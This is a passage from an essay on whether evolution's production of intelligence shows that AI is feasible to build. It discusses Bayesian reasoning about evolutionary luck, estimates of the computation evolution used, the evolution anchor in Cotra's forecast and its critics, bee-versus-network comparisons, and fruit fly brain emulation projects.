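The premise could fail because evolution had resources that engineers lack. A trait can count as easy to evolve even if it took hundreds of millions of years and vast numbers of animals, living in a real world that nobody had to simulate. Nearly every animal can heal a wound, for example, but engineers cannot yet build machines that repair themselves nearly as well.

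Engineers may also find it fairly easy to build a kind of cognition that is very hard to evolve. Natural selection isn't directed at intelligence, and much of it goes into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. It can also get stuck with a mediocre design when every small change would be for the worse, whereas an engineer can start again. In an online comparison of bees and machines, Eleni Shor (posting as guicost) noted that people use a few quadrillion times more computation to add numbers than a desktop computer does.

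These possibilities limit how much an engineer can learn from a waypoint. Let E mean that a level of cognition is easy to evolve, and F that engineers can feasibly build it. If the animals are evidence about F only because they are evidence about E, then:

change in P(F) = [P(F | E) − P(F | not E)] × change in P(E)

Suppose an engineer gives F a 90 per cent chance if E is true and a 60 per cent chance if E is false. If the evidence from octopuses raises her confidence in E from 50 to 95 per cent, her confidence in F rises only from 75 to 88.5 per cent. If she thinks engineers are equally likely to succeed whether or not E is true, that evidence should not change her confidence in F at all.

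### The cost of repeating evolution

The more literal version of the evolutionary argument, in which programmers breed intelligence on computers, depends on the cost of the search. If evolution on one planet used C operations and succeeds with probability p, programmers who blindly repeated it would need 1/p attempts on average:

expected cost ≈ C / p

We can estimate C by counting animals and their neurons, but we can't estimate p from the fact that humans evolved, at least under SSA. The programmers should expect to need twice as much computation as evolution used on Earth if p is one half, and a trillion times as much if p is one in a trillion.

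Repeated waypoints limit p only for the stretch after the common ancestor. In the earlier example, where 2 lineages out of 20 evolved complex brains, the estimated chance of at least one success was 88 per cent, so correcting for luck would add only about 14 per cent to the effort needed for that stretch. We have no such limit for the stages before the worm or for the path from clever animals to humans, although the dates are evidence against a hard step that became possible only after our split from chimpanzees.

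Programmers could use much less computation than C/p if they did not restart after every failure. In the earlier example of two hard steps, each with an expected waiting time ten times the habitable period, one planet in 200 succeeded, so restarting each time would take about 200 runs. A single simulation that continued until it succeeded would take only about as long as 20 runs, because it would keep the first step once it had achieved it.

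This saving disappears if the luck came from a single early event, such as the evolution of a nervous system that happened to be easy to extend. Programmers who started with a bad design could run the simulation forever without success. They would have to recognise the dead end and try another design, which Shulman and Bostrom thought people could do better than evolution.

### Does early luck matter to a builder?

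The difficulty of building AI depends only on the evolutionary stages that an engineer must repeat. Suppose that nerve cells evolve on one suitable planet in ten billion, and that human-level intelligence follows on one in a hundred of those. Repeating the whole history would take a trillion attempts on average, but an engineer who started with working artificial neurons would need only a hundred. The improbable origin of nerve cells would then make observers very rare without making AI hard to build.

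The same goes for much of the rest of life's history. Computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry that powers cells. Shulman and Bostrom also thought it fairly unlikely that lucky geology or a lack of meteor impacts would correspond to any serious problem in AI design. They were less sure about neurons, because models of them predict a lot but could still leave out something important.

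The artificial neurons in most AI systems are very simple. Each one adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and applies a fixed rule to the total. A commenter on Shor's post quoted research in which imitating one neuron from the cortex took a network five to eight layers deep and up to 256 units wide. That is about 1,300 to 2,000 artificial neurons for one real one. The network was imitating a detailed computer model of the cell, which may be incomplete.

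If real neurons differ only in this way, the builder needs more computing power but not more luck. She has a bigger problem if the models leave out how cells learn, or how genes guide them into useful circuits, since a network can copy a cell's responses at one moment without copying either. The computer scientist Eric Baum, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, argued that the organisation of the genome already contained something valuable for evolving intelligence. If he is right, starting with artificial neurons lets a builder skip less of the evolutionary process than she thinks.

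### How much computation did evolution use?

To estimate C, Shulman and Bostrom started with the 10¹⁹ insects alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, together they have 10²⁴ neurons, which Shulman and Bostrom multiplied by ten to allow for other animals. They estimated that simulating 10²⁵ neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons were.

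The inputs they give lead to a higher figure at the low end, as this table shows:

| Type of simulation | Operations per second for each neuron | Operations per second for the one-year run |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Electrically realistic neurons | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| Realistic neurons divided into many parts | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

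The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶ operations per second. Computers were becoming ten times faster every 6.7 years, so a century of progress at that rate would have raised the figure to about 10³¹. Shulman and Bostrom expected that avoiding evolution's inefficiencies would save many powers of ten, but could not say whether it would be 5, 10 or 25. They doubted that the savings would be enough for this version of the argument to succeed.

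Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used a similar estimate in a well-known 2020 forecast of when anyone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the industrial revolution. She made six guesses, called biological anchors, about the computation required. As the research group Epoch AI explains, the evolution anchor is the guess that training would take as much computation as evolution has performed since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the typical animal was like a tiny worm, with 10²¹ of them alive at once, each performing about 10⁴ operations per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ operations. The least demanding simulation in the table would need about 3 × 10⁴¹ in its one-year run, so the two estimates nearly agree.

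Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 10 per cent, but some people valued it as an upper limit. Her colleague Holden Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defended the whole method as a way to set bounds. On this reasoning, AI should be possible once computers can perform 10⁴¹ operations, even if engineers have found nothing better than imitating evolution. But C is an upper limit only if p is not small. If p were one in a trillion, blind repetition would take 10⁵³ operations on average.

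C was the subject of much of the debate about the anchor. Nuño Sempere objected that Cotra had counted the animals' brains but not their environment. Doubling the computation to simulate the environment too would provide about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each square metre of Earth's surface, which might be enough for a rich one. But that is only 10,000 operations per second for each worm, and nobody knows how detailed an environment has to be for intelligence to evolve in it.

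*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt, sets an upper limit on C based on the energy that Earth receives from the Sun. If life had turned that energy into computation as efficiently as a human brain does, it could have performed 6 × 10⁴⁰ operations. At the efficiency of the whole human body, the limit is 2 × 10⁴⁰. Both figures are slightly below Cotra's, but neither corrects for luck. Even if life on Earth used little energy, life on most planets might have used as much without producing observers.

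The anchor has since become less important. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, judges that Cotra's central forecast of the 2050s was about twenty years too late, and that removing every anchor except the one based on the human brain would hardly have changed it. Her main error was to assume that better algorithms would make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, when the gain was closer to 200 per cent. Over five years, those rates compound to factors of about 4 and 243. Shulman and Bostrom had been unable to estimate how much clever design would save. The larger gain is direct evidence that it can save a great deal, although it is measured against earlier software rather than evolution.

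### Bees against an image classifier

Cotra had also claimed that computer vision models were about as capable as bees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of computation. Shor tested this during an internship at Open Philanthropy by comparing published results on few-shot learning, in which a learner sorts new images after seeing only a few examples of each kind.

The bee results came from a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. It resembled the matching task in the Y-shaped maze, but each bee chose from four pictures instead of two. Over three days of training, each bee received about 80 rewards for finding an exact match. The experimenters then tested the bees with new pictures, where the right answer was not an exact match but belonged to the same category as the sample, such as landscapes or star-shaped flowers. The bees chose correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared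 with 25 per cent for guessing.

Shor compared the bees with a 2019 network by Lee and colleagues that sorted small images into five categories, given one example of each. The network was right 72.8 per cent of the time. Shor estimated that the bees would have scored about 55 per cent with five choices, although their pictures may have been harder to tell apart.

The network needed about 20 million operations per image. Shor estimated the bee's computation by multiplying estimates of its neurons, its synapses and the work each one does, counting only the third of the brain most involved in learning and guessing that each choice took five seconds. The result was 20 billion operations, 1,000 times the network's figure. Estimates of the computation in a brain are uncertain by a factor of about 100, so Shor treated the result as rough support for Cotra's claim and only weak evidence that machines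 are more efficient.

In the comments, the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that the comparison was unfair to bees. The network only classified images, while a bee also uses its eyes to judge distance and detect movement. A bee might also recognise the right picture but fly somewhere else. Shah guessed that a transformative AI would need about 20 times less computation than a human brain, rather than 1,000 times less. Shor had already acknowledged that bees can learn a new task from far fewer examples than machines need.

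Another commenter objected that Shor had compared the computation needed to run a trained system, when most of the computation goes into training it. This matters for the waypoint argument because C is the computation needed to find a design, and a design that takes little computation to run may have taken a great deal to find. The network does show that engineers could match one of a bee's harder visual skills without repeating insect evolution, and that holds regardless of how lucky the first bees were.

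### Flies in computers

Researchers have gone furthest with the fruit fly, and they have tried both training a controller for a simulated fly and copying a real fly's brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes a controller trained by Vaxenburg and colleagues. The simulated fly has 67 body segments and adhesive feet, and the simulation includes air forces on its wings. The controller is an artificial neural network that learned through rewards and by imitating recordings of real flies. The simulated fly could walk, make rapid turns in flight and follow a winding trench without hitting the sides. The engineers found a working controller without evolving one, although they relied partly on recordings of behavior that had evolved.

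Researchers copying a brain start from a connectome, a map of its neurons and their connections. In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems said it had connected a model of a fly's brain, with 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, to a simulated body. According to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, the company claimed this was the first whole-brain emulation to produce several behaviours in a body. A video showed the simulated fly rubbing its front feet together and drinking from a bowl. But The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the brain model came from a 2024 paper, and that Eon had not released the new part, which linked the brain to the body.

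That link can produce most of the behavior. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the brain of a nematode worm to the body of a fly. The worm's connectome received signals from the fly's senses, and a trained network translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The result walked very much like a fly, and the researchers called it "biologically meaningless". They meant it as a warning to biologists, but it is encouraging for engineers because training can apparently produce realistic walking even when the brain belongs to an animal without legs.

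*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) used the fly's connectome as the layout of a controller for its body. Given the worm result, we should credit the fly's wiring with such a success only if other wirings do worse in the same test. *The cyborg fly* (2026) reports that reflexes survive when engineered actuators move the body but that coordination needs stand-ins, which suggests that the wiring contributes more to some behaviours than to others.

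Simulating a fly's neurons no longer takes a supercomputer. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), a hobbyist's web page, describes a model of 166,700 neurons that runs at 1.46 times the speed of a real fly on a consumer graphics card. The model receives images from a webcam and drives a small walking machine, whose motion sensors send signals back. The neurons that would move the fly's legs set only the speed of the motors on each side and don't coordinate individual steps.

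Many similar projects appeared online in September 2026, after the release of a new connectome. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Patrick Mineault (2026) checked those whose source he could find and concluded that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. One project seemed to show a fly playing a virtual-reality rhythm game, but its creator said that it had been overtrained on a single track and made little use of what the fly saw.

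Even a perfect copy of a fly would not show that flies were easy to evolve, because its makers would have taken the design from evolution without repeating the search. This helps engineers, because a brain that evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is no harder to copy than an equally complex brain that evolves everywhere.

Engineers no longer need evidence from evolution that an ability is feasible once machines have it. Machines also haven't acquired abilities in the order that Moravec's comparison of robots with animals might suggest. By early 2026, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, AI systems were completing tasks that take people hours, although nobody had first built a machine that could do everything a bee does. Animals remain useful evidence about abilities that machines still lack, such as learning as much as a bee does from so few examples. Honeybees prove that a very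 small brain can learn this way, however unlikely they were to evolve.
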